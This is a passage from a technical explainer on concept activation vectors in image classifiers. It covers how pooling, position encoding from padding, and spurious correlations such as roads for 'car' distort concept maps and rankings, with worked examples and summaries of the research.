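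The offset can hide this kind of error. If b is −4.4 in the example, the probe gives the zebra in grass 0.6 and grass alone −0.4, so it classifies both correctly. Each cell receives a quarter of the offset, −1.1, which changes the map of the zebra in grass to 0.9, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1. Hiding the negative values leaves only the zebra bright, so the map looks correct. But the same probe gives the zebra on sand −2.4 and classifies it as having no stripes.

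Rescaling can have the same effect. De Santis and colleagues hide negative values and then rescale each map between two limits. To set the limits, they calculate a typical high value for each example picture's map using the contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. The upper limit is the median of these means over the concept pictures, and the lower limit is their median over the negative pictures.

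For the zebra in grass, the contraharmonic mean is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.4, and for grass alone it is 1. If the concept pictures are all like the first and the negative pictures are all grass, the displayed map is 1, 0, 0, 0. If the negative pictures score near 0, the lower limit is also near 0 and the map is about 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7. The negative pictures therefore affect the map through both the vector and the scale.

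De Santis and colleagues suggest using concept maps to check whether a CAV represents the intended concept, without having to sort images. The example suggests including pictures that separate the concept from its usual surroundings, because the score for the zebra on sand shows the fault even when the map of the zebra in grass looks right.

### How pooling and size change a ranking

The order of the same three pictures depends on how the analyst combines the positions. All the scores below use the weights (1, 1).

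| Score | Zebra in grass | Grass alone | Zebra on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Cosine, flattened | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Cosine, after adding up each channel | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Dot product, after taking each channel's maximum | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Best single position | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The flattened cosine ranks the picture of grass alone first, although it is the only picture without stripes. The flattened CAV has eight weights of 1, so it points towards an activation spread evenly over the grid. Grass covers all four cells in that picture, while the zebra on sand has its whole activation in one cell.

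Pooling moves the zebra in grass to the top of the ranking. Its channel totals, (2, 3), point in nearly the same direction as (1, 1), even though no cell has both stripes and grass. Grass alone and the zebra on sand tie because each has only one of the two features the vector combines. Averaging the channels instead of adding them gives the same cosines.

Taking each channel's maximum ranks both zebras above the grass, despite the faulty vector. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022) describes the average as a measure of how much of a feature there is, whereas the maximum is the feature's value at its strongest position. Grass has a large total here only because it covers many cells. But the maximum can combine values from different positions. For the zebra in grass it gives (2, 1), which no single cell contains, so the score doesn't divide into a map whose cells add up to it. Scoring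 each position and keeping the highest score avoids such mixtures.

Size matters even if the vector is perfect. Suppose k of the n positions have exactly the activation w, the channel weights of a pooled CAV, and the other positions are empty. The dot product is k‖w‖², the flattened activation has a length of √k ‖w‖, and the flattened CAV has a length of √n ‖w‖. The flattened cosine is therefore

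k‖w‖² / (√k ‖w‖ × √n ‖w‖) = √(k/n)

A concept that fills a quarter of the frame has a cosine of 0.5, however clearly it appears. After pooling, the cosine is 1 whatever the concept's size, because the pooled vector is a multiple of w.

Real photographs seldom have empty surroundings. If the rest of the frame has an activation of the same strength at a right angle to w, size matters after pooling too:

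| Share of the frame with the concept | Flattened, empty surroundings | Pooled, empty surroundings | Flattened, other content | Pooled, other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Half | 0.71 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking by cosine therefore places close-ups higher. Ranking by dot product does too, because the dot product grows in proportion to k. A zebra photographed from twice as far away covers about a quarter of the area, so its dot product is about a quarter as large. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect that training probes on each channel's maximum would remove the dependence on size, but they didn't test this.

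The choice of pooling also affects which parts of an object a network learns to mark. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling rewards a network for finding every part of an object, whereas maximum pooling rewards it only for finding the most distinctive part. In one of their networks, average pooling had only a small advantage: the error in locating objects, with five guesses allowed, was 43%, compared with 45% for maximum pooling.

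### Training on single positions

The most direct way to obtain a vector that is valid at single positions is to train it on single positions. Fong and Vedaldi did this in *Net2Vec*, using photographs in which people had outlined each concept. The method has four steps:

1. For each channel, find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all photographs and positions.
2. At each position, replace the channel's activation with 1 if it is above the threshold and 0 if not.
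3. Multiply these ones and zeros by a weight for each channel, add them up, and turn the total into a probability that the concept is there.
4. Enlarge the resulting map to the size of the outlined area, compare the two point by point, and adjust the weights to reduce the errors.

Most concepts cover little of a photograph, so a vector could score well by predicting that the concept is nowhere. To prevent this, step 4 gives more weight to errors inside the outline. If a concept fills 5% of the average photograph, a point inside the outline has a weight of 0.95 and a point outside has a weight of 0.05.

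This training would correct the vector in the zebra example. Each photograph of a zebra in grass provides one cell of stripes inside the outline and three cells of grass outside it. A positive weight for grass would worsen the predictions for those three cells, so training reduces that weight. A probe trained only on whole pictures gets such counterexamples only if the negative set contains grass.

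But outlining a concept doesn't guarantee that the vector will match it. If another feature covers the same area as the concept, the surroundings contain no examples that separate the two. This plausibly explains why the vectors that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained on outlined cars responded to shiny metal. Their version uses the activations themselves instead of ones and zeros, and shrinks the outlined area to the grid instead of enlarging the map.

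Schwalbe notes that Net2Vec amounts to a convolution with a window of one position, which makes it fast to compute. A later method uses larger windows. These help if a single position holds too little information to identify the concept, but they make the prediction less local.

The main drawback is the need for outlines. Fong and Vedaldi had them for 682 of the 1,189 concepts they studied, and for none of the scenes or textures, so they could train a whole-image vector for "striped" but not one based on outlined areas. Net2Vec also needs a separate model for each concept, according to *CE-FAM* (2025), which presents another method that represents concepts as weighted combinations of activation maps.

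Labels for whole images are much easier to collect, so many later methods use them and accept the extra premise. Graziani and colleagues find directions in averaged activations and use them to weight the full activation maps. De Santis and colleagues do the same with pooled CAVs. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) uses a network trained to match images with text. It converts the activations at each of 49 positions into concept scores, then arranges the scores for one concept in a 7 × 7 heat map.

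*ConEx* uses a segmentation model, rather than people, to outline areas that match a description such as "yellow beak". The classifier processes each area with the rest of the photograph masked out. The CAV is the difference of means between these areas and areas showing other concepts. *ConEx* then pools the vector and applies it to complete photographs, using the same weighted sum as De Santis and colleagues. Masking keeps the background out of the vector, but the complete photographs still include it, so the activation at the beak can depend on the leaves around it.

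## What happens when the concept sits elsewhere in the picture?

A CAV learned from pictures with stripes on the left may miss stripes on the right. For example, suppose a layer has one channel, which detects stripes, and two positions, left and right. If every concept picture has stripes on the left and the negative pictures have none, the average activations are (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the flattened CAV is (1, 0). A new picture with stripes on the right has the activation (0, 1). Its dot product with the CAV is 0, so it ranks no higher than a picture without stripes, and its concept map is blank.

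When the imbalance is milder, the CAV favors one side less strongly. If 80% of the concept pictures have stripes on the left and the rest have them on the right, the CAV is (0.8, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.97 with a picture that has stripes on the left and 0.24 with one that has them on the right. Adding a mirrored copy of every concept picture changes the CAV to (0.5, 0.5), which has the same cosine with both pictures.

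A pooled CAV has one weight for the channel, so it gives a picture with stripes on the left and one with stripes on the right the same score, even if all the concept pictures had stripes on the left. This works only if the channel responds to stripes the same way on both sides. Suppose the network instead has one channel for stripes on the left and another for stripes on the right. Concept pictures with stripes on the left then give the two channels weights of 1 and 0, and even the pooled CAV misses stripes on the right.

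### Two kinds of position dependence

Nicolson and colleagues define position dependence separately for activations and for CAVs. Activations are position dependent if some function of them gives the concept's location. This condition is easy to satisfy. The function can be as complicated as necessary, so one exists unless two pictures with the concept in different places have exactly the same activations.

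A CAV depends on position, for two given locations, if every picture with the concept at the first location has a larger dot product with it than every picture with the concept at the second:

a₁ · v > a₂ · v

This definition allows no exceptions. In practice, Nicolson and colleagues also plot the dot products for both sets of pictures and check how far apart the two distributions are.

### Coloured shapes with known locations

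Their synthetic data set, Elements, lets them control where a concept appears. Each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects, each 48 to 80 pixels across. An object has a colour, a brightness, a size, a shape, a texture, a shift in how the texture lies on the shape, and coordinates. The standard version has six colours, five shapes and three textures (spots, stripes and solid).

Every combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", is a class, and an image can belong to several classes. Because each image has four objects, a network can't recognise striped triangles just by finding stripes somewhere and a triangle somewhere else. A network with high accuracy must therefore use the right concepts, so the researchers can check TCAV scores against a known answer. Generating an image takes 0.004 seconds, compared with about 4 seconds for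 CLEVR, an older data set of rendered 3D shapes.

For an ordinary CAV for "red", all four objects in each image of the concept set are red, and the negative set contains random images. For the position experiments, Nicolson and colleagues restricted the concept to one part of the image, such as the left or right. They also trained networks on a version of Elements with extra classes that depend on location, such as "striped triangles on the left".

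The stripes in real photographs couldn't be moved, so part of each picture was greyed out. Greying out the edges gave a concept set for "striped middle", and greying out the middle gave one for "striped edges".

### Measuring a vector's weight at each position

To see which positions a flattened CAV depends on, Nicolson and colleagues rearrange its weights into the shape of the activation map and compute the length of the weights at each position:

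spatial norm at position i = √(Σ_c v(i, c)²)

Suppose there are two channels, and a CAV has the weights (3, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The spatial norms are 5 and 0, so nothing on the right can affect the CAV's dot product with an activation. It can't affect the directional derivative either, because that is a sum over positions:

S(x) = Σ_i g(i) · v(i)

Here g(i) is the gradient of the class output at position i. A position with a norm of zero contributes nothing, but one with a large norm may also contribute little, because the gradient there may be small or at a right angle to the weights.

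Averaging the weights across positions would be less informative than taking their spatial norm. With weights of (2, −2) and a gradient of (1, −1), the contribution is 2 + 2 = 4, but the average weight is 0. The spatial norm is about 2.8.

When the concept could appear anywhere in the concept pictures, the norms, averaged over 30 CAVs, were even across the grid. When the concept appeared in only one area, the norms were highest in roughly that area. This was true for "red" in Elements and for "striped" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The dot products also depended on location. Both the CAVs for stripes on the left and those for stripes on the right separated pictures by which side the stripes were on.

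The norms are even only on average. The 30 CAVs for "striped" were trained on the same concept pictures but different negative pictures, and each had its own uneven pattern of norms. For example, two vectors with norms of (1.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 1.4) average to (1, 1), but ranking with the first one still favours the left, so checking the norms matters when using a single CAV.

Equal norms don't prove that a vector is independent of position. Suppose its weights on two channels are (1, 0) on the left and (0, 1) on the right. Both norms are 1, but an object that activates only the first channel scores 1 on the left and 0 on the right. A pooled CAV has equal norms by construction, so they can't show whether its channels depend on position. Comparing scores for a picture and its mirror image would detect both uneven norms and changes in channel weights, at least between left and right.

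### Striped triangles on the left

A network trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left" should be sensitive to stripes on the left but not to stripes on the right. Nicolson and colleagues tested this with TCAV scores. The scores were high for "striped" and "triangle", and for both concepts restricted to the left. When the concepts were restricted to the right, the scores often didn't differ significantly from those of CAVs for random pictures.

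In the two-position layer, for example, suppose the class output is twice the stripes channel's value on the left, so its gradient is (2, 0).

| CAV | Weights (left, right) | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Striped, left | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Striped, right | (0, 1) | 0 |

Comparing the two restricted vectors reveals that the network ignores stripes on the right, which the ordinary CAV does not show. Nicolson and colleagues therefore propose such comparisons as a test of translation invariance, meaning that a network's output stays the same when an object moves. This test applies to a particular concept and class, unlike a general test of whether predictions stay the same after a shift.

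The vectors can also disagree when a class has no obvious link to location. *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (Nicolson, 2024) gives examples from the ImageNet classes "anemone fish" and "spiny lobster" in which the scores for the edge and middle versions of a concept are on opposite sides of the neutral value. In Elements, vectors for opposite locations disagreed for "striped blue squares", a class whose definition doesn't mention location.

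These selected examples show that disagreement is possible, but not how common it is. The ImageNet cases are also harder to interpret than those from Elements, where the same shapes and textures can appear anywhere. Greying out the middle of a photograph removes different content than greying out its edges, so the two vectors may differ because of content as well as location.

The result of this test depends on the layer. In ResNet-50's last map, the gradient is the same at every position because the network averages the map before its final linear step. Two vectors with the same channel weights, one for the left and one for the right, would therefore get the same score there. Nicolson and colleagues found location-dependent scores at earlier layers of a ResNet-50 trained on Elements. But the network can recognise "striped triangles on the left" after averaging the last map only if some channels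 in that map respond differently to the left and the right. How it forms such channels needs explaining, since every filter uses the same weights at every position.

### How padding reveals the border

The answer lies in the padding at the edge of the grid, which usually consists of zeros. Suppose an image is a row of five identical pixels, each with the value 1, and a filter adds each pixel to its two neighbours. With zeros beyond both ends, the results of applying it once and then twice are

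2, 3, 3, 3, 2

5, 8, 9, 8, 5

The pixels are identical, but after two layers the values show how far each position is from the nearest end. A filter that copies the value to its left would produce 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 from the original row, which marks only the left end. Later layers can combine such signals with a stripes channel to make a channel that responds to stripes on the left.

Networks trained on ordinary photographs contain information about position in the image. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a small extra layer to predict each position's coordinates from the activations. On photographs, the correlation between the predicted and true left-to-right positions was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the extra layer received the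 raw pixels instead. On plain white images, which contain no cues to position, the correlation for ResNet-152 was 0.99.

The effect reaches beyond the border. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, shrank photographs to 56 pixels, placed each one in the top-left or bottom-right of a black square, and added a black border of varying width around the square. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two placements when the border was 128 pixels wide, which is more than the distance from any pixel in a 224-pixel-wide photograph to its nearest edge (at most 112 pixels). Filters pretrained on ImageNet carried the information further from the border than random filters did, so training strengthens the effect.

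They also showed that a network may rely on position in the image when the task doesn't require it. The task was to decide whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with the red block on the left were near the top, and pairs with the green block on the left were near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and another reversed it.

| Border handling | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, reversed |
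|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Padding copied from the opposite side | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual padding, the network mostly learned position (top or bottom) instead of the order of the colours. The wider padding prevented this by letting every part of a filter pass over every pixel. Position is a weaker cue in real photographs than in this experiment, where it was perfect, though Kayhan and van Gemert note that sofas tend to be near the bottom and sky near the top.

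*Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) found that networks without padding don't encode position in their internal representations. This is compatible with the first row, though the two seem to conflict. Without padding, every value in a map comes from a full window of real pixels, so a channel means the same thing everywhere in the map. But fewer windows cover the pixels near the border, and an object there can be missing from the map altogether, so the network's final output can still depend on where the object was.

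Skipping positions also makes activations change when an object moves. A network is translation equivariant if shifting the picture shifts its activation maps by the same amount and changes nothing else. In ResNet-50's last map, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so a 16-pixel shift is half a position, and the values have to change. Kayhan and van Gemert found that a ResNet-50 predicted the same class for two shifted versions of a picture 90.2% of the time with the usual padding, 91.4% with the wider padding, 91.7% with a blur that softens the effect of skipping positions, and 92.8% with both changes.

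### Position that survives pooling

Pooling averages each channel over all positions, but it keeps whatever the channels encode about position. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed a small photograph in one cell of a black grid and trained a network to identify the cell from its averaged activations. The network was 100% accurate on grids of 9, 25 and 49 cells, whether the padding used zeros, mirrored values or repeated edge values.

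That network had learned to predict location, but Islam and colleagues could also predict the cell from a frozen ResNet-18 that had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs. They applied one set of weights to the channels at every position and averaged the results, which is equivalent to a linear probe on pooled activations. A CAV trained on pooled activations could therefore represent a position such as "top left" as well as a texture such as "striped".

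They then looked for the channels responsible in a ResNet-50 that labels every pixel of a street scene. They ranked the channels by how much their average activation changed between a picture and its mirror image. The network's score measures how well its labelled areas overlap the correct ones. It fell from 74.0% to 71.9% when they switched off the top 100 of the 2,048 channels, and to 73.4% when they switched off 100 random ones. With 500 channels switched off, the score was 64.7% for the top channels and 70.5% for random ones.

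Mirroring also reverses the shapes of objects, so a channel's response might change for reasons other than position. To allow for this, Islam and colleagues repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and found a similar pattern. They also identified the channels that respond most to pedestrians on the left. Switching off the top ten reduced the score for the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while switching off the top ten channels for the right reduced it by 0.08.

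The meaning of these channels clearly depends on position. The network's task probably contributes to this, because road, buildings and sky occupy predictable parts of a street scene. Position is less useful for classifying images, so such channels may matter less in an image classifier.

### The upper corners of "building"

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' concept maps for "building" often highlighted an upper corner, which may reflect position-dependent channels in an image classifier. The researchers suspect that the corner is used to check for sky. Sky also seemed to matter in the photographs without buildings that their probe wrongly accepted.

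A flattened CAV can easily learn to highlight only the corner of the sky, because it has separate weights for the corner. Pooling the activations made this pattern much less common, as expected, but didn't remove it. This surprised Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, since a channel that detects sky should highlight the whole sky. A pooled CAV uses the same weights everywhere, so it can highlight the corner alone only if the activations there differ from those in the rest of the sky. The researchers attribute this difference to padding.

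That explanation fits the evidence that ImageNet classifiers encode position, but the researchers didn't test it directly. One test would be to move the same patch of sky to the middle of the photograph and see whether the activations change. Something else may distinguish the corners, such as the slight darkening that many lenses produce.

### When position is part of the concept

For some concepts, a CAV that ignores position would be wrong. Some photographs of skin lesions have dark corners because they were taken through a circular opening. A dark patch in the centre is more likely to be the lesion itself. If a layer had only a channel for darkness, and that channel responded the same way everywhere in the image, a pooled CAV couldn't distinguish dark corners from a dark centre of the same total area.

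Nicolson and colleagues examined such concepts in a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They labelled pictures that had dark corners, dark rectangular borders or a ruler, any of which could mislead the network, and trained 30 CAVs for each concept with 70 pictures. In the earlier layers they tested, the spatial norms were high in the corners for "dark corners" and high in the centre for medical concepts that describe the lesion, which is usually in the centre of the data set's photographs. The CAVs' accuracy for dark corners and dark borders fell in later layers, where the norms also varied less between locations, so an earlier layer is a better choice for these concepts.

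The norms for "dark borders" were high mainly at the top, which suggested the CAV would miss borders elsewhere. Nicolson and colleagues retrained it after randomly flipping the pictures horizontally and vertically. Accuracy improved, but the norms remained lopsided, which implies the network itself represents borders unevenly. Flipping suits this concept because a dark border can be on any side. It would damage a CAV for "striped left", since every horizontally flipped picture would show stripes on the right.

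Even with flipping, the TCAV scores didn't show clearly whether the melanoma network relied on these features. There was weak evidence that it was sensitive to dark corners. For the ruler, the scores suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another, although the two layers' CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point.

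## What if the vector has learned something that accompanies the concept?

Cars usually stand on roads, so a probe meant to detect cars can score well by detecting roads. An analyst would still call its vector "car". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much ordinary CAVs rely on such spurious correlations.

### Learning "car" without any cars

The test covered the 148 kinds of object for which they had trained ResNet-50 probes. Each kind appeared in at least 150 labelled photographs and filled at least 1% of the image area. For each object, the researchers did the following:

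1. They took the ordinary probe, trained on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it.
2. They ran this probe on further photographs without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted.
3. They trained a new probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negative photographs.
4. They tested both probes on the same 100 photographs with the object and 100 without it.

The false-positive probe was trained without images of the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine of 0.62, while the closest pair of ordinary vectors for different objects, countertop and toilet, had a cosine of 0.54.

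A probe can therefore be fairly accurate without having learned the concept. The cosine is harder to interpret. The false positives are by definition photographs that the ordinary vector scores highly, so a vector learned from them is bound to resemble it. For example, if a probe had learned only the shape of cars, its false positives might be vans and tractors, and a probe trained on those would also detect cars.

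The false positives help show whether a probe has learned the concept or something that accompanies it. The false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings, so that probe probably relied on surroundings, just as the probe for "building" seemed to rely on sky. The false positives for "dog" shared features of living animals, including some that dogs have.

### Changing the background

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also replaced the background of each test photograph with a random image that didn't contain the concept. The ordinary probe's accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. (The 83% is an average over five repeats, so it differs slightly from the 81% in the false-positive test.)

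| Vector | Accuracy, original background | Accuracy, random background |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, flattened | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| Difference of means, flattened | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% |
| Trained on outlined areas, flattened | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| Trained on outlined areas, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The ordinary probe kept less than a sixth of its advantage over guessing. The vectors trained on outlined areas lost much less, but the best of them still reached only 61%, so the test may cause part of the drop. A pasted object can have unnatural edges, and the new background can change the activations at the object because each position's receptive field covers the whole picture.

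Odd-looking pictures are probably not the full explanation, though. The researchers also mirrored the photographs, removed their colour or added noise, and measured the cosine between the resulting change in activation and the CAV. The average absolute cosine was 0.01 to 0.02 for these edits and 0.06 for the new backgrounds.

More training pictures help classifiers more than they help the difference of means. Suppose a layer has one channel for cars and one for roads, and 90% of the concept pictures but only 20% of the negative ones show a road. The difference of means gives the road channel a weight of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, however many pictures there are. Adding random negatives, as Wenkmann and Garreau advise, would make this weight more precise but no smaller. A classifier can reduce the weight once it has enough pictures of cars without roads and roads without cars. In the experiments, classifiers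 kept improving as the number of training pictures grew from 10 to 250, but the difference of means didn't.

### Why the top images still look right

With weights of 1 for cars and 0.7 for roads, three photographs score as follows:

| Photograph | Activation (car, road) | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | (1, 1) | 1.7 | 0.98 |
| Car in a showroom | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| Wide, empty road | (0, 2) | 1.4 | 0.57 |

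The top result looks right because it shows a car, but there are errors further down. The dot product ranks the empty road above the car in the showroom. The cosine avoids that mistake here, but it still ranks the showroom car below the car on the road. In a large collection, street scenes could fill the whole first page of results.

The accuracies roughly indicate the effect on a whole ranking. If the scores again form two bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 83% at the best cut-off corresponds to an AUC of 0.91, and one of 55% to an AUC of 0.57. A ranking of pictures with random backgrounds could be better than these figures imply, because the probe learned its cut-off from ordinary photographs and a ranking doesn't use one.

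### Red triangles

The companion can also be another concept. Nicolson and colleagues call the vector v for one concept entangled with a second concept if it also separates the second concept's pictures from their negatives:

a⁺ · v > a⁻ · v

Here a⁺ is the activation of any picture in the second concept's set, and a⁻ is that of any picture in its negative set.

They trained networks on three versions of Elements, their synthetic data set of coloured shapes, to control how closely two concepts were associated. These versions had three colours, four shapes and three textures.

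| Rule for the training images | Cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" |
|---|---|
| Every combination is equally likely | No positive association |
| Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| Red and triangle always occur together | Almost as high as between repeats of the same concept |

They then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". When every combination was allowed, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too. But the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images containing striped triangles, some of which could be green or blue, so it could evidently recognise them without red. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red, and that the score was high because the vectors for "red" and "triangle" overlapped.

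The lack of errors doesn't quite prove this. Every red shape in that version was a triangle, so the network could have treated red as extra evidence of a triangle without making a mistake. A version with red squares would be a better test.

A weak correlation between concepts may do little harm. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that probes identified known concepts consistently well until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached 0.5, and less well beyond that. In the version where only triangles can be red, the correlation between "red" and "triangle" is exactly 0.5 if the nine permitted combinations of colour and shape are equally common. That version would then be at the point where the probes' performance starts to fall.

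Nicolson and colleagues also found that vectors for different colours often had negative cosines, so a vector for "red" also encodes "not blue" and "not green". They attribute this to the network, which has learned that a shape can have only one colour. But the negative set alone can produce the same effect. Suppose a layer has a separate channel for each of three equally common colours. The difference of means for red is then

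(1, 0, 0) − (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3)

For blue it is (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3), and the cosine between the two is −0.5. With k colours the cosine is −1/(k − 1), or −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative cosines in the six-colour version of Elements, although they used classifiers, for which the formula is only a guide.

This also affects rankings. A picture with the activation (1, 0, 0) has a dot product of 2/3 with the vector for red. If the picture also contains blue, its activation is (1, 0, 1) and the dot product falls to 1/3, although it contains just as much red.

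Real photographs are less tidy, and Nicolson and colleagues doubt that such groups of opposites would appear in them. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the vector for "field" was most similar to those for "grass" and "earth". The vector for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge", and many of the example pictures of hedges also showed a path or road.

### Changing only the negative pictures

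Schnoor and colleagues derived a formula for the expected difference of means. It implies that a feature accompanying the concept cancels out only if its average strength is the same in the concept set and the negative set.

Nicolson and colleagues saw how much the negative set matters when they studied a melanoma classifier. Besides rulers, dark corners and dark borders, they tested 12 clinical concepts, such as streaks and vascular structures (visible blood vessels). Experts had labelled each feature as regular, irregular or absent.

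With random negatives, the CAVs for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using images labelled "absent" as negatives raised this to 60% to 75%. The CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80% to 90%, possibly because these concepts are simpler. If so, a probe for a difficult clinical sign could easily pick up a ruler that often appears next to it.

The "absent" negatives improved accuracy but changed what the vectors represented. The vectors for concepts with opposite meanings often became the most similar. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular vascular structures, and zero or negative similarity with all the others. This pattern disappeared with random negatives.

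Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the CAVs for opposite concepts are similar because they share a negative set. Suppose one channel responds to blood vessels and another to how regular they are. Regular vessels have the activation (2, 1), irregular ones (2, −1), and skin without visible vessels (0, 0). Subtracting the activation for skin without visible vessels leaves the other two unchanged, with a cosine of 0.6, because both point mainly in the direction of visible vessels. Subtracting the activation for irregular vessels from the one for regular vessels instead gives (0, 2), which isolates regularity. This is a relative CAV, and it suits a doctor who already knows that there are vessels and wants to sort the pictures by how regular the vessels are.

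Nicolson and colleagues trust neither set of clinical vectors. Yet many TCAV scores were consistent across layers with either kind of negative example, and irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Someone who looked only at the scores would have little reason to doubt the vectors.

### One concept, two photo collections

The concept pictures matter as much as the negatives. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a ResNet-18 scene classifier to learn CAVs for the same 32 concepts from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal.

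The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the average cosine between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k photographs.

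Some of the disagreement may instead come from unstable training, since vectors from linear classifiers can vary widely even when the concept pictures stay the same. But the choice of collection also affected a method that doesn't learn CAVs. When Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 individual channels with the concepts that activated them most, 60 got very different labels from the two collections. One was labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

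They recommend using images similar to the network's training images, and only concepts that are easy to learn. In their tests, concepts were often harder to detect than the scenes they were supposed to explain. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used toilets, showers, countertops, bathtubs and screen doors, all of which were harder to detect than bathrooms. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the scene classifier was trained directly on the scenes, while the concepts were detected with only a linear probe on the features of a network trained on ImageNet.

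If bathrooms are easier to detect than toilets, a probe for "toilet" may mostly detect bathrooms. This could explain why the vectors for "toilet" and "countertop" were the closest pair in the study by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, and why the vectors for "towel" and "sink" were also close to the one for "toilet".

### Adding harder negatives

The simplest remedy is to include hard negatives, which are pictures that show the companion without the concept, such as empty roads for "car". In the earlier example, roads appeared in 90% of the concept pictures, so they would cancel out of the difference of means only if 90% of the negatives showed roads too. Adding a few empty roads would hardly change the negatives' mean, although it could change a classifier's boundary.

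*What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) illustrates the logic with vision-language models, which process images and text. The models must infer a concept from one picture that shows it and a few that don't. If the positive picture is a camel and a negative one is a rabbit with the same texture and pattern, the concept must be the camel's shape. The models scored at most 0.58 when they saw only the positive picture or only the negatives, and scored higher only when they saw both.

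An analyst has to know what accompanies the concept before collecting hard negatives, which are pictures that show the companion without the concept. The probe's false positives can reveal the companion and can also serve as hard negatives. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest searching for hard negatives but didn't test whether this improves the vectors.

Sometimes there are too few suitable pictures. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept Based Models* (2023) trains a separate model for each concept and adjusts the weight of images that show only one of two correlated concepts, with promising initial results. This can't help if the two concepts always occur together, as in the version of Elements where every triangle is red and nothing else is.

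### Subtracting the companion

Another approach is to correct the vector after training. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted the part of each ordinary CAV that pointed along the false-positive vector. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

v_corrected = v − (v · u) u

where v is the ordinary CAV and u is the false-positive vector. For "car", synthetic images optimised to match the corrected vector showed much less road and vegetation.

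The correction can also go too far. If the vector has weights of 1 for cars and 0.7 for roads, and the false positives are all empty roads, u is (0, 1) and the corrected vector is (1, 0), as intended. But if some of the false positives show vans, which partly activate the car channel, u might point along (0.5, 1). The corrected vector is then (0.52, −0.26), so a road lowers an image's car score.

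Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, separate many concepts at once. They worked with photographs of celebrities, in which beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. Starting from difference-of-means vectors, they minimised

L = L_CAV + α × (sum of cos² over all pairs of vectors)

The first term, L_CAV, keeps each vector close to its concept's direction, and the second pushes the vectors towards right angles to each other. The number α sets the balance between the two terms. If α is too large, the vectors will probably become perpendicular but no longer represent the concepts. Erogullari and colleagues therefore monitor the AUC during training, and an analyst can stop when it drops too far.

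The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular with little loss of AUC, both for the faces and for cartoon birds whose beaks and tails the researchers had deliberately correlated. But a high AUC on pictures with the same correlations doesn't show that a vector has isolated its concept. More convincingly, adding the corrected "necktie" vector to a generative model's activations could insert a necktie without a moustache, whereas an ordinary CAV might add both.

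Perpendicular vectors can still include other concepts. Suppose the channels are necktie, beard and man, and the ordinary vectors are (1, 0, 1) for "necktie" and (0, 1, 1) for "beard". Subtracting from the beard vector the part that points along the necktie vector gives (−0.5, 1, 0.5). This new beard vector is perpendicular to the necktie vector, but it still includes "man" and now has a negative value for "necktie". Some concepts, such as beard and moustache, should overlap anyway because both are facial hair.

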